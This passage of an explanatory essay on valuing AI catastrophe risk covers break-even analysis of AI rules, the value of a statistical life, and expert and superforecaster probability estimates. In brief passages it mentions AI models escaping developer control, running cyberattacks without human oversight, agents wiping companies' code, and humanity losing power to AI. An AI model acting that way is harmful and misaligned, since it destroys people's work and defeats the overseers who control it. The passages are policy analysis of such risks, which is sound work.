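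In the example above, using the central VSL and a 3% rate would raise the value of the weaker measures from $162 billion to about $400 billion, enough to cover their $300 billion cost. But if those measures achieved only a tenth of the reduction, they would be worth $160 billion, still too little to cover it. The reply works only if the reduction is spread fairly evenly across the package or the true cut in risk is well above 0.1 points. Nobody has estimated the effect of each measure, so the AI research could be the best purchase in the package or the worst.

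The value of each measure also depends on which others the government has already funded. In an example from the paper, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and the observatory would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point.

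According to the American Economic Association's summary of *Averting Catastrophes*, by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, the amount people are willing to pay for protection against one disaster depends on how much risk they already bear from others. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can therefore break down when several catastrophes threaten at once, which makes it harder to judge protective measures one at a time.

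### Foreigners and people not yet born

The same 0.1-point cut would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, 27 times the American total. At $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate, that is worth about $18 trillion. If American lives are valued at $7 million and all others at $1 million, the low end of the range the OECD suggests across richer and poorer countries, the total is about $3 trillion. The package easily passes a cost-benefit test in both cases.

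The value for foreigners is lower because they have smaller incomes, and poorer workers accept more danger for less money. According to The Harvard Crimson, this was one of Posner's reasons for not multiplying $7 million by the world's population. The reviewer expected many readers to find the lower value repugnant enough to reject the whole method.

Shulman and Thornley leave foreigners out of their headline figure but see a case for including them, and note that the Biden administration counted harm abroad when it priced carbon emissions. US budget officials have since returned to guidance that focuses on Americans. For smaller countries, the benefit to their own citizens would not justify paying for the whole package. Britain has about a fifth as many people as the United States, and its government values a life at roughly £2 million, so the benefit to Britons would be around $50 billion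 against a cost of $400 billion. Shulman and Thornley suggest that countries could share the cost, which might also justify a measure too expensive for the United States alone. Such agreements are hard to reach, and every country has a reason to let the others pay.

Counting people who do not yet exist can make the total far larger. RealClearScience reports that if every present and future human life is worth $50,000, extinction would cost $150 quintillion, which implies 3 quadrillion people. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would then be worth $150 quadrillion, more than a thousand years of world output at today's level.

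Shulman and Thornley call this problem overshooting. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have reason to raise taxes sharply, cut Social Security and medical care, and pay researchers large salaries to stop developing technologies that carry even tiny risks. It might build sealed colonies where residents train to restart civilisation. Voters would remove such a government, and Shulman and Thornley think those voters would have good moral grounds to object. They therefore recommend that people who care about the far future campaign for ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The best measures against extinction already pass that test, and further spending would reduce the risk by much less per dollar.

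Someone can believe that future lives matter as much as present ones and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of its citizens. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that many longtermists, the people most concerned with humanity's long-run future, don't accept the extreme argument for unlimited sacrifice. They answer that the more moderate views don't tell an official how much risk reduction a billion dollars has to buy. Cost-benefit analysis does give a threshold, which seems an advantage, though a precise threshold is less useful when the risk reduction itself is a guess.

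They would also count concern for the future, measured by what living people will pay for it. If each American would pay $5 a year for refuges that help civilisation recover, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. The Justice Department's analysis of disability rules offers a precedent, since it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

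*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (*Risks*, 2025) counts future people directly and produces a much smaller sum. In it, economists at National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan estimate the value of halving all human-made extinction risk from 2026 to 2125. They assume humanity could survive for up to 1.6 million more years, give future and present lives equal weight, and convert expert opinions into a yearly extinction risk of 0.07% to 1.5%. Under these assumptions, halving the risk for a century adds 35 to 49 years to humanity's expected survival.

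The gain is small compared with 1.6 million years because the model returns the risk to its old level in 2126. If the yearly risk is R, halving it for a century prevents extinction with a probability of about 50R, and humanity can then expect to survive about another 1/R years. Multiplying these gives a gain of about 50 years, whatever R is, as long as it is fairly small. The $150 quintillion figure, by contrast, counts every potential future life as lost, as if no later disaster would have prevented any of those lives. The value of future people therefore depends heavily on whether the danger passes or continues.

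The article's dollar totals are less reliable than its survival figures. It values each year of life at world output per person, about $13,100. It gives the total benefit as $1,315–1,831 trillion in one place and $3,582–4,988 trillion in another, without explaining the difference. Calculating from its stated inputs gives about $3,900–5,400 trillion.

The article also surveys earlier work. A 2016 review by Mechler found that benefits were typically about four times costs in studies of disaster protection. Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude that the world should invest a significant part of its income in preventing extinction from AI. Kemp and colleagues (2022), writing about climate change, argue that expected values are not enough for catastrophic risks. Agreement on spending is fairly broad, but many of these studies rely on the same kind of expert guesses, so they are weaker independent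 confirmation than their number suggests.

### How the discount rate changes the answer

Over ten years, the discount rate makes a moderate difference. The benefit of Shulman and Thornley's package is $1.27 trillion without discounting, $945 billion at 3% and $646 billion at 7%, and it exceeds the cost in every case. Over a century, the rate can determine whether benefits exceed costs, because a loss of $1 trillion a hundred years from now is worth $52 billion today at 3% but only about $1.2 billion at 7%.

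Economists usually discount future benefits because money invested today grows and people prefer to have good things sooner. The Taiwanese economists reject discounting for their main calculation because it would give almost no weight to distant generations. They tested positive rates, but any rate above 0.0001% a year produced negative benefits for some levels of risk, a result they call unreasonable. The official 3% is 30,000 times that rate. Applying 3% to their range of risks, with constant output, reduces the gain from 35–49 years of world output to roughly 0.4–4.4 years. The gain is still very large, but most of it now comes from people alive this century, and it depends strongly on the assumed risk.

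### Pricing regulation instead of spending

In *Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?* (*European Journal of Futures Research*, 2024), Bodo Herzog, an economist at Reutlingen University, applies the VSL to AI regulation. He assumes a 0.001% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people and values each life at $9 million. The total loss would be $72 quadrillion, so the expected loss is $720 billion. He concludes that safety measures are worthwhile if regulation costs the world less than that.

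The comparison doesn't account for how much of the risk a rule would remove. The $720 billion is the expected harm from AI, so a rule is worth that much only if it removes the entire risk. A rule that removed a tenth of it would be worth $72 billion. Herzog describes 0.001% as the benchmark in the literature but cites no study for it. That figure is one five-thousandth of the 5% median from one of the surveys of AI researchers that Jones and others use.

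Herzog then estimates the probability from a simulation of American productivity growth between 1950 and 2034. His model links economic growth to the intensity of AI use, and AI use to risk. It gives a chance of 0.002% to 0.006% by 2100, which raises the expected loss to between $1.44 trillion and $4.32 trillion. Productivity figures contain no information about how AI systems fail or how criminals might use them, so the narrow range reflects the model's assumptions more than knowledge of the danger. Herzog also calls these risks "normal" rather than existential, yet he multiplies their probability by the deaths of everyone on Earth.

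Herzog's policy advice comes from a separate theoretical model, in which a regulator weighs the benefits of AI against its risks. For normal risks, the regulator looks for the point where more AI use would do as much harm as good. For existential risks, the answer is all or nothing, and Herzog favours prohibiting the applications that pose them. The all-or-nothing result follows from his assumption that each unit of protection costs the same and removes the same amount of risk, so if one unit is worth buying, all of them are. Jones's model has diminishing returns, so it usually recommends something in between.

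Herzog concludes that governments should regulate AI little or not at all below the high-risk threshold, because its benefits probably exceed $4.32 trillion in damage. He supports this by comparing the damage with world output of $105 trillion. The relevant comparison is between the harm a rule would prevent and the benefits it would hold back, and he estimates neither. His theory includes the effectiveness of regulation, which he says plays an essential role, but he leaves it out of the dollar calculation.

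### The calculations side by side

The table uses each author's own inputs, with Jones's baseline for comparison.

| Study | What it prices | Baseline probability | Effectiveness | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posner (2004) | Human extinction | Not part of the figure | Not part of the figure | $600 trillion | A price for the loss only |
| Matheny (2007) | Extinction by asteroid | About 1 in 100 million a year, or less | 50% this century | Human life for as long as *Homo erectus* survived | Benefit far above cost |
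| Shulman and Thornley, cautious case | American deaths in a catastrophe that kills 5 billion | 1.85% in ten years, all three causes | About 5% | 183 million deaths at $7 million each | $646 billion, against a cost of $400 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred case | The same | The same | About 27% | 183 million deaths at $11.8 million each | $8.05 trillion, over 20 times the cost |
| Herzog, benchmark | Death of everyone from AI | 0.001% | 100%, by implication | $72 quadrillion | $720 billion |
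| Herzog, simulation | The same | 0.002–0.006% by 2100 | 100%, by implication | $72 quadrillion | $1.44–4.32 trillion |
| *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* | Extinction from all human-made causes | 0.07–1.5% a year | 50% for a century | Up to 1.6 million years of world output, undiscounted | $1,315–1,831 trillion or $3,582–4,988 trillion |
| Jones (2025) | Extinction by AI, counting Americans alive today | 1% in ten years | About a third, at the best level of spending | $10 million per person | Spend 15.8% of GDP a year, or nothing if the cost runs for all ten years |

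## How much must a rule reduce the risk to pay for itself?

A law that costs $10 million a year pays for itself against a $1 billion disaster if it makes that disaster at least one percentage point less likely each year. An analyst can calculate this threshold without knowing how likely the disaster is. Jones had to assume how fast spending lowers the risk of extinction, and Shulman and Thornley had to assume that their package lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Break-even analysis doesn't require such an assumption because it calculates how large the reduction must be.

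### Dividing the cost by the loss

The calculation is one division:

**Required cut in yearly probability = yearly cost ÷ loss**

The break-even reduction is in percentage points, so the analyst needs the baseline probability to express it as a share of the risk. If the $1 billion disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, the $10 million law must halve that chance to pay for itself. If the chance is 0.5%, the law can't pay for itself by preventing this disaster alone, because even eliminating the risk would not be enough.

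Discounting usually doesn't change the required risk reduction, since the cost and the protection both recur every year. It matters when the protection comes late. If developers pay for twenty years but the law lowers the risk only in the second ten, the required cut in each of those later years is 2.3 points at a 3% discount rate and 3.0 points at 7%, compared with one point if the protection lasted all twenty years.

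The 2003 version of Circular A-4, which federal agencies now follow, recommends this method, called "threshold" analysis, when benefits or costs that an agency can't quantify are likely to be important. The agency asks how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule stopped being worth its cost. The method suits rare disasters because an agency can often price the damage from an attack or an industrial accident but has too few past cases to estimate the probability.

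The Department of Homeland Security has used break-even analysis for rules against terrorism, which raise the same problem. In *Risk Analysis* in 2008, Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of the research organisation RAND published an example, a plan to require travellers entering the United States by land from Canada or Mexico to show a passport or similar document. Using a commercial model built for insurers, they estimated the country's expected loss from terrorism at $2.7–5.2 billion a year, depending on how they valued casualties. The rule would have to prevent 7–13% of that loss to cover its cost. If the true risk were half as high, the rule would have to prevent 14–26% of it.

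That result gives a sceptic a specific claim to dispute, that checking documents at land crossings would prevent about a tenth of the country's terrorism losses. But Willis and LaTourrette could state the required reduction as a share of the risk only because the insurers' model supplied a baseline. AI catastrophe has no past cases, so analysts can usually state the required reduction only in percentage points.

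### One disclosure law and several disasters

Suppose a hypothetical law requires the developers of frontier models to publish their safety practices, and complying costs them $10 million a year in total. A full cost estimate would also include any benefits of AI that the law delays. How much the law must reduce the risk to pay for itself depends on the disaster it is meant to prevent.

One candidate definition of catastrophic risk comes from California's SB 53, a 2025 law made up mostly of disclosure and reporting duties. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in certain ways, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

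To pay for itself, the hypothetical law must cut the yearly probability of a $1 billion event by one percentage point. An event that kills 1.3 million Americans, the toll of Covid-19, would be a $13 trillion loss at $10 million per death, so the required cut is about one in 1.3 million. The table applies the same $10 million to these and other disasters.

| Disaster | Loss | Required cut in yearly probability | Equivalent to averting one every |
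|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths (SB 53's casualty threshold) | $500 million | 2 percentage points | 50 years |
| $1 billion in property damage (SB 53's damage threshold) | $1 billion | 1 percentage point | 100 years |
| Attack on power grids that destroys 1% of a year's GDP | $300 billion | 1 in 30,000 | 30,000 years |
| 1.3 million American deaths | $13 trillion | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.3 million years |
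| Death of all 340 million Americans | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 in 340 million | 340 million years |

The same law, at the same cost, needs to reduce risk 13,000 times more to pay for itself if the disaster is the $1 billion event than if it is the pandemic. An opponent can pick the $1 billion event and say that a disclosure rule will never prevent one such disaster a century, while a supporter can pick the pandemic and say that the law needs to do almost nothing, and both can have the arithmetic right.

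Analysts can't use the statutory thresholds to choose a disaster size, because lawmakers wrote them to mark which risks companies must plan for. They set a minimum size, not an average. They are also inconsistent in dollar terms. At $10 million per death, SB 53's casualty threshold is worth half its damage threshold, and less if the victims are injured and survive. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which match at that price. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set its main damage threshold at $500 million. To pay for itself against an event of that size, the hypothetical law would need to cut the annual risk by two percentage points.

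A state also has to decide whose losses to count. California has about 39 million residents, so a pandemic that killed 1.3 million people across the country would kill around 150,000 of them. If legislators counted only Californians and the companies still paid $10 million, the required cut in risk would rise from one in 1.3 million to one in 150,000.

Spread over the whole population, $10 million is about three cents per American, in return for a cut of about three in a billion in each person's yearly risk of death. People can easily afford that, unlike the sums the formula can produce for extinction, so the low figure for the pandemic does not come from applying the value of a statistical life beyond what people could pay. It is less clear that anyone has a settled preference about so small a change in risk.

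### Disasters of every size

Most laws would guard against disasters of many sizes, so an analyst who picks only one size is making a strong assumption about the rest. A more realistic calculation assumes the law reduces the frequency of all disasters between $1 billion and $13 trillion by the same proportion. The result then depends on the average loss, which depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger.

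The next table assumes that each tenfold increase in size makes disasters rarer by the same factor. The rule still costs $10 million a year, and the required cut applies to the chance of any disaster in the range.

| Each tenfold step up in size makes disasters | Average loss | Required cut in yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times rarer | $2 billion | 0.5 percentage points |
| 32 times rarer | $3 billion | 0.34 percentage points |
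| 10 times rarer | $9.5 billion | 0.11 percentage points |
| 3 times rarer | $114 billion | 0.009 percentage points, or 1 in 11,000 |

The required cut now varies by a factor of about 57, still large but far less than 13,000. Using the pandemic calculation alone amounts to assuming that every disaster is as bad as the worst one in the range, while using the $1 billion calculation alone amounts to assuming that none is worse than the statutory minimum. Both assumptions are hard to believe, and anyone who relies on one should have to defend it.

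AI's record contains no disasters of this size, so nobody can use it to pick the right row. Analysts could borrow the pattern from cyberattacks, pandemics or industrial accidents, but those patterns differ, and a law that covers all three would need a mixture. The law might also reduce small disasters more than large ones. A company that publishes its testing practices may catch an ordinary flaw in its safeguards and miss the rare failure that leads to mass deaths. In that case, the low figures in the bottom row understate the risk reduction the law needs to break even.

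### What would have to be true for AI safeguards

In October 2025 RAND published Brian Jackson and David Frelinger's report *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*. RAND summarises it as a cost-benefit logic for "what must be true" if prevention, mitigation and response are to justify their costs. The subtitle mentions industrial accidents, "9/11s" and extinction events. According to Jackson (2026), *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, the two built scenarios by analogy with cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. The losses range from millions of dollars to billions or more, and even the largest of these incidents fall well below a national catastrophe.

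For the smaller incidents in that range, break-even analysis gives the number of incidents a rule must prevent rather than a probability. A law that costs $10 million a year would have to prevent one $10 million incident every year, or two that cost $5 million each. Regulators could compare that number with a record of incidents, if developers and their customers reported them. The case for a rule is therefore easier to test when it rests on small incidents than when it rests on a pandemic.

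Including mitigation and response changes the calculation in another way, because they limit the damage from an incident instead of making it less likely. Jackson and his colleague Michael Vermeer have studied one response measure, an internet cut-off switch for local emergencies involving AI. Suppose a city spends $10 million a year on emergency measures against an incident that would cost $1 billion and has a 2% chance of happening each year. The measures break even if they halve the damage, because 2% of $500 million is $10 million. If the chance is 1%, they must prevent all of the damage, and if it is lower, they can't pay for themselves. So this calculation needs a baseline probability, which break-even analysis for prevention doesn't.

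Jackson takes response seriously because of an argument by the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, because operators can't foresee every way failures will interact and tight connections leave them little time to react. Jackson thinks that adding fast, unpredictable AI agents to such systems will make accidents a permanent feature. He lists past accidents, including agents that wiped companies' code and an AI tool whose instructions led to a data breach. If Perrow is right, a rule that only tries to prevent accidents will never remove all the baseline risk, however strict it is.

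### Counting net benefits over time

Jackson's 2026 paper considers the costs and benefits of advanced AI over time rather than a single disaster. Governments and companies talk about a race to build advanced AI first. Jackson argues that the winner receives a stream of benefits, along with a stream of costs from accidents, misuse and disruption, and that what matters in the long run is which country or company accumulates the most net benefits. On this view, better risk management can give a country an advantage as well as improve safety.

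He describes four futures. In all of them advanced AI brings large benefits, and they differ in how much damage comes with it:

1. Occasional small incidents cost much less than AI brings in.
2. More frequent or larger incidents use up most of the gains, leaving a small net benefit.
3. Frequent, large-scale disruption costs slightly more than the gains.
4. Damage far exceeds the gains, though it stops short of extinction.

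For the two middle futures, Jackson draws one curve for a country that gets advanced AI first and another for a runner-up that gets it later but has 5% lower costs from AI accidents. In the second future, the runner-up eventually overtakes the winner. In the third, the winner's losses keep growing while the runner-up accumulates a small gain.

The curves are hypothetical and have no dollar amounts. The table uses invented numbers to show what drives them. It assumes that AI is worth 100 units a year to each country and that the runner-up starts three years late. Only the yearly cost of accidents changes from row to row.

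| Future | Winner's yearly cost | Winner's yearly net | Runner-up's yearly net | When the runner-up's total passes the winner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | +50 | +52.5 | After 63 years |
| 2 | 95 | +5 | +9.75 | After about 6 years |
| 3 | 102 | −2 | +3.1 | Ahead from the start |
| 4 | 150 | −50 | −42.5 | Ahead from the start, though both lose |

A 5% advantage looks decisive in the middle rows because costs there are almost as large as benefits, so a small change in cost greatly changes the difference between them. When costs are half the benefits, the runner-up needs 63 years to catch up, by which time much else will have changed. Jackson treats risk management as less critical in the first two futures than in the last two. He gives no probabilities for any of these futures, so a government can't use his paper to calculate the value of better risk management.

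The table shows the most a country should pay for the advantage. The 5% saving is worth 4.75 units a year in the second future but only 2.5 in the first, and a package of safeguards that costs more than the saving leaves the country worse off. A break-even test would also require knowing which costs the country can avoid. Jackson expects damage to spread across borders in the worse futures, so even a country that never adopted AI would pay for other countries' accidents without sharing the gains.

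Jackson leaves out how gains and losses fall on different people. He warns that the benefits and costs may go to different parts of a population or to different generations. A country can therefore have a net gain in his totals while most of its citizens lose.

The paper offers only indirect support for a frontier AI rule. Jackson writes that a durable strategy depends less on how developers build models than on how people deploy them and in what environment. He means steps by individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and governments, and regulation might drive some of those steps. A hospital could reduce the cost of an AI failure by keeping a manual backup, without any new duty on the developer.

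RAND's centre on advanced AI paid for the work from its own income and gifts. Its supporters include Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, philanthropic funders that also pay for work on AI risk. RAND states that donors have no influence over its findings. The paper's emphasis on everyday accidents at least gives readers who doubt extinction scenarios a reason to care about AI safety.

### Is that cut plausible?

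A break-even figure still leaves the reader to guess whether the rule can reduce the risk by the required amount. It can look more objective than Shulman and Thornley's 0.1 points because the analyst hasn't guessed the rule's effect.

Readers can at least begin to debate whether publishing safety practices would prevent one $1 billion disaster a century. It would probably do so only if the practices became much better than they would otherwise have been, or if outsiders spotted dangerous gaps and forced developers to fix them. Experience could hardly settle the question, because a law that prevented exactly one such disaster a century would prevent an average of only 0.1 in its first decade.

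Ordinary judgement gives little guidance in the pandemic case. The required reduction in risk, one in 1.3 million a year, is about a third of the chance that Chevalier gives for an asteroid devastating the United States. Few people have any sense of whether a disclosure law reduces the risk of an engineered virus by that much. Those who say it surely does seem to be judging only whether the law does any good at all.

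When the required cut in risk is so small, an analyst can't assume that the law reduces risk at all. Writing disclosure reports could take engineers away from safety work, or an attacker could learn from a published safety plan which safeguards to avoid. If the law raised the risk by one in a million, the harm would exceed the benefit of the required cut. An analyst who uses the $13 trillion pandemic loss therefore needs separate evidence that the law reduces risk overall.

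RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes a study in which 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy judged 11 categories of legal measures over three rounds in January and February 2025. They expressed limited optimism about whether most of the options were feasible or desirable, and their scepticism grew from round to round. Feasibility and desirability are different from effectiveness, so the ratings don't show that a disclosure law falls short of its break-even point. They do suggest that a legislator shouldn't assume a small break-even reduction in risk is easy to achieve.

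Break-even analysis is also a poor way to choose between rules, because the result depends only on a rule's cost and the size of the loss it is meant to prevent. A well-designed testing requirement and a pointless paperwork requirement have the same break-even point if they cost the same and are meant to prevent the same disaster. If readers accept any tiny reduction in risk as plausible, the paperwork requirement passes too.

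If the potential loss is large enough, even very expensive rules pass. Suppose a licensing system for AI developers costs $10 billion a year, a thousand times as much as the disclosure law. To break even, it would have to cut the yearly probability of a catastrophe that kills all Americans by about one in 340,000. At $100 billion a year, the required cut is one in 34,000. Jones reasons similarly about spending when he tells the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that a risk that is "there and not zero" justifies action because life is so valuable. But his model has a safeguard that the break-even formula lacks, because it recommends spending nothing when money removes too little risk.

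Two checks would make a break-even test less misleading. An analyst can compare the rule with other uses of the same money, because a $10 million law that passes the test may still do less good than $10 million spent on virus monitoring or hospital cybersecurity. The analyst can also run the calculation with smaller disasters. A $10 billion licensing system can't pay for itself by preventing one $1 billion incident a year, even if it is certain to prevent that incident. Its supporters would have to argue that it prevents much larger disasters or many incidents each year, and specify which.

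## How far does the answer depend on the assumed probability of catastrophe?

The dollar value of a frontier AI rule is proportional to the baseline probability of catastrophe, and published estimates of that probability differ by a factor of thousands. If a rule removes a tenth of the risk that AI kills all 340 million Americans, and an analyst values each life at $10 million, the rule's benefit is $340 trillion multiplied by the baseline probability.

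| Extinction risk without the rule | Risk the rule removes | Value of the rule | Value per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 percentage points | $17 trillion | $50,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 percentage points | $340 billion | $1,000 |
| One in a million | One in 10 million | $340 million | $1 |

Each row matches a real estimate, though the estimates cover different periods. AI researchers in a large survey gave a median of 5%, a group of sceptics in one study gave 0.1%, and a panel of skilled forecasters gave one in a million for extinction by 2030. The highest of these is 50,000 times the lowest, while the highest VSL on the EPA's list is about 23 times the lowest.

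In Jones's model, whether to spend anything also depends on the probability. With his baseline inputs, his condition for spending nothing implies that the best amount is zero when the ten-year extinction risk is below about 0.24%. If the cost runs for all ten years, as it should, the cut-off is about 2.4%.

### Who supplies the probabilities?

Estimates from well-known individuals vary the most. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists their values for "p(doom)", the probability of disaster from AI. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 10–20%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, calls any number a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some people mean extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Only estimates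 of extinction can be used with the table above.

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It reports that the 2023 survey had 2,778 participants from six leading AI publication venues. Asked for the chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, participants gave a median answer of 5%, whether or not the question set a limit of 100 years. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reports that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance above 10%.

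The newest figures are harder to trace. Richard Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reproduces a December 2024 survey that appears to be the fourth wave. A quarter of its respondents put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter said 25% or more. If all of that risk were of extinction, a rule that removed a tenth of it would be worth $3.4 trillion at the lower quartile and $85 trillion at the upper one. The upper figure is $250,000 per American, more than most people could pay.

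The survey answer combines extinction with people losing power to AI systems. It can't simply go into a formula that multiplies by deaths, because people who lose power may still be alive, and no wage study measures what they would pay to avoid that outcome. Critics also suspect that worried researchers were more likely to respond. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its method, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate how robust it is.

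The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, used more exact questions. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the participants were 80 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record on short-range predictions) and 89 experts in various fields. Over four months they made forecasts, discussed them and tried to persuade each other. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to fewer than 5,000 people. The table gives the median forecasts for AI.

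| Event | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The experts and superforecasters disagree most about extinction in the next few years, the risk a legislator would want to know about when voting on a law for current developers. The experts' estimate of 1.1% by 2050 is about 0.4% a decade, which is enough to justify spending in Jones's original model but not in the corrected one. The superforecasters' 0.03% is about 0.01% a decade, too low to justify any spending in either version.

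After months of argument had barely changed anyone's views, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* found that many of their disagreements came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

### What the newer panels add

The institute now runs a panel that answers new questions every few months. The panel's latest results, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), come from a survey between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Forecasters estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. They gave one estimate for a world of slow progress, where AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and another for a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans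 at cognitive and physical tasks.

If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. So people disagree about the chance of catastrophe partly because they disagree about how capable AI will be, and a cost-benefit analysis could use separate baselines for slow and rapid progress.

The same survey covered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gives this a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, or roughly 4% and 5% a year. The two groups nearly agree, though the superforecasters are now the more worried, so the size of the loss becomes the main uncertainty. At 4% a year, a rule that removes a tenth of the risk is worth $2 million a year if the disaster kills 50 people and $400 million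 a year if it does $100 billion of damage.

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* describes another of the institute's studies with a defined event, which surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median specialist put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI met certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams at solving virology problems. If each death is valued at $10 million, wherever the victim lives, the added 1.2 percentage points of risk amount to an expected loss of at least $12 billion a year.

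AI systems now make such forecasts too. The economist Tim Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, where AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They also forecast losses as small as a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people can check against events. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, though, the Forecasting Research Institute found them much worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the odds of a crash. A cost-benefit analysis needs a conditional forecast because it compares the risk with a rule to the risk without it.

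Human forecasts have a similar problem. A baseline should leave out the rule's effect, but most forecasters give the risk they actually expect. A reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists probably assume governments will ban or curb dangerous AI. The latest panel supports that suspicion, since its median expert sees a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union restricts the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If forecasters are counting on such rules, their figures understate the risk without the rules, and an analyst who uses those figures will undervalue the rules.

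### From forecasts to dollars

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, converts the superforecasters' medians into money with Shulman and Thornley's method:

1. Multiply the 0.73% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 by a tenth of the projected world population. This gives 7.1 million expected deaths, about 0.3 million of them American.
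2. Value each American death at $7 million.
3. Discount the total at 3% a year, as if every death came at the end of the period.
4. Take 1% of the result, for a measure that removes one hundredth of the risk.

That measure would be worth $8.4 billion to the United States, or about $300 million a year over the 28 years. The writer admits not checking the calculation, but the stated inputs do produce this figure. The estimate is low because the method assumes that a catastrophe kills exactly 10% of people, while the definition requires more than that.

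The post uses only the superforecasters' numbers for AI. Substituting the domain experts' medians, with everything else unchanged, gives the last column below.

| A 1% cut in the risk of | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | $8.4 billion | $58 billion |
| AI extinction by 2050 | $3.4 billion | $125 billion |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | $5.9 billion | $33 billion |
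| AI extinction by 2100 | $10.5 billion | $83 billion |

A measure that costs $1 billion passes in every cell, while one that costs $50 billion passes in three of the eight, all in the experts' column. Even sceptical forecasts can therefore justify spending $1 billion, if someone can find a measure that removes 1% of the risk for that amount. For comparison, the post cites Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent $10–50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020, though nobody knows how much risk that money removed.

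### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should disregard such probabilities. In their view, a state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a forecaster must be able to justify a probability to a sceptic. They consider three ways to do this and think all of them fail for extinction by AI.

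One way to estimate the probability of catastrophe is to count similar events in the past. Car insurers do this when they count accidents among drivers who live in the same city, a group that statisticians call a reference class. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't tell from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

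Another way is to calculate the probability from a theory. That works for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would ruin agriculture. Physics also answered the Second World War fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, when Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it could not, as Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts. No comparable theory covers how AI will develop and how people will govern it.

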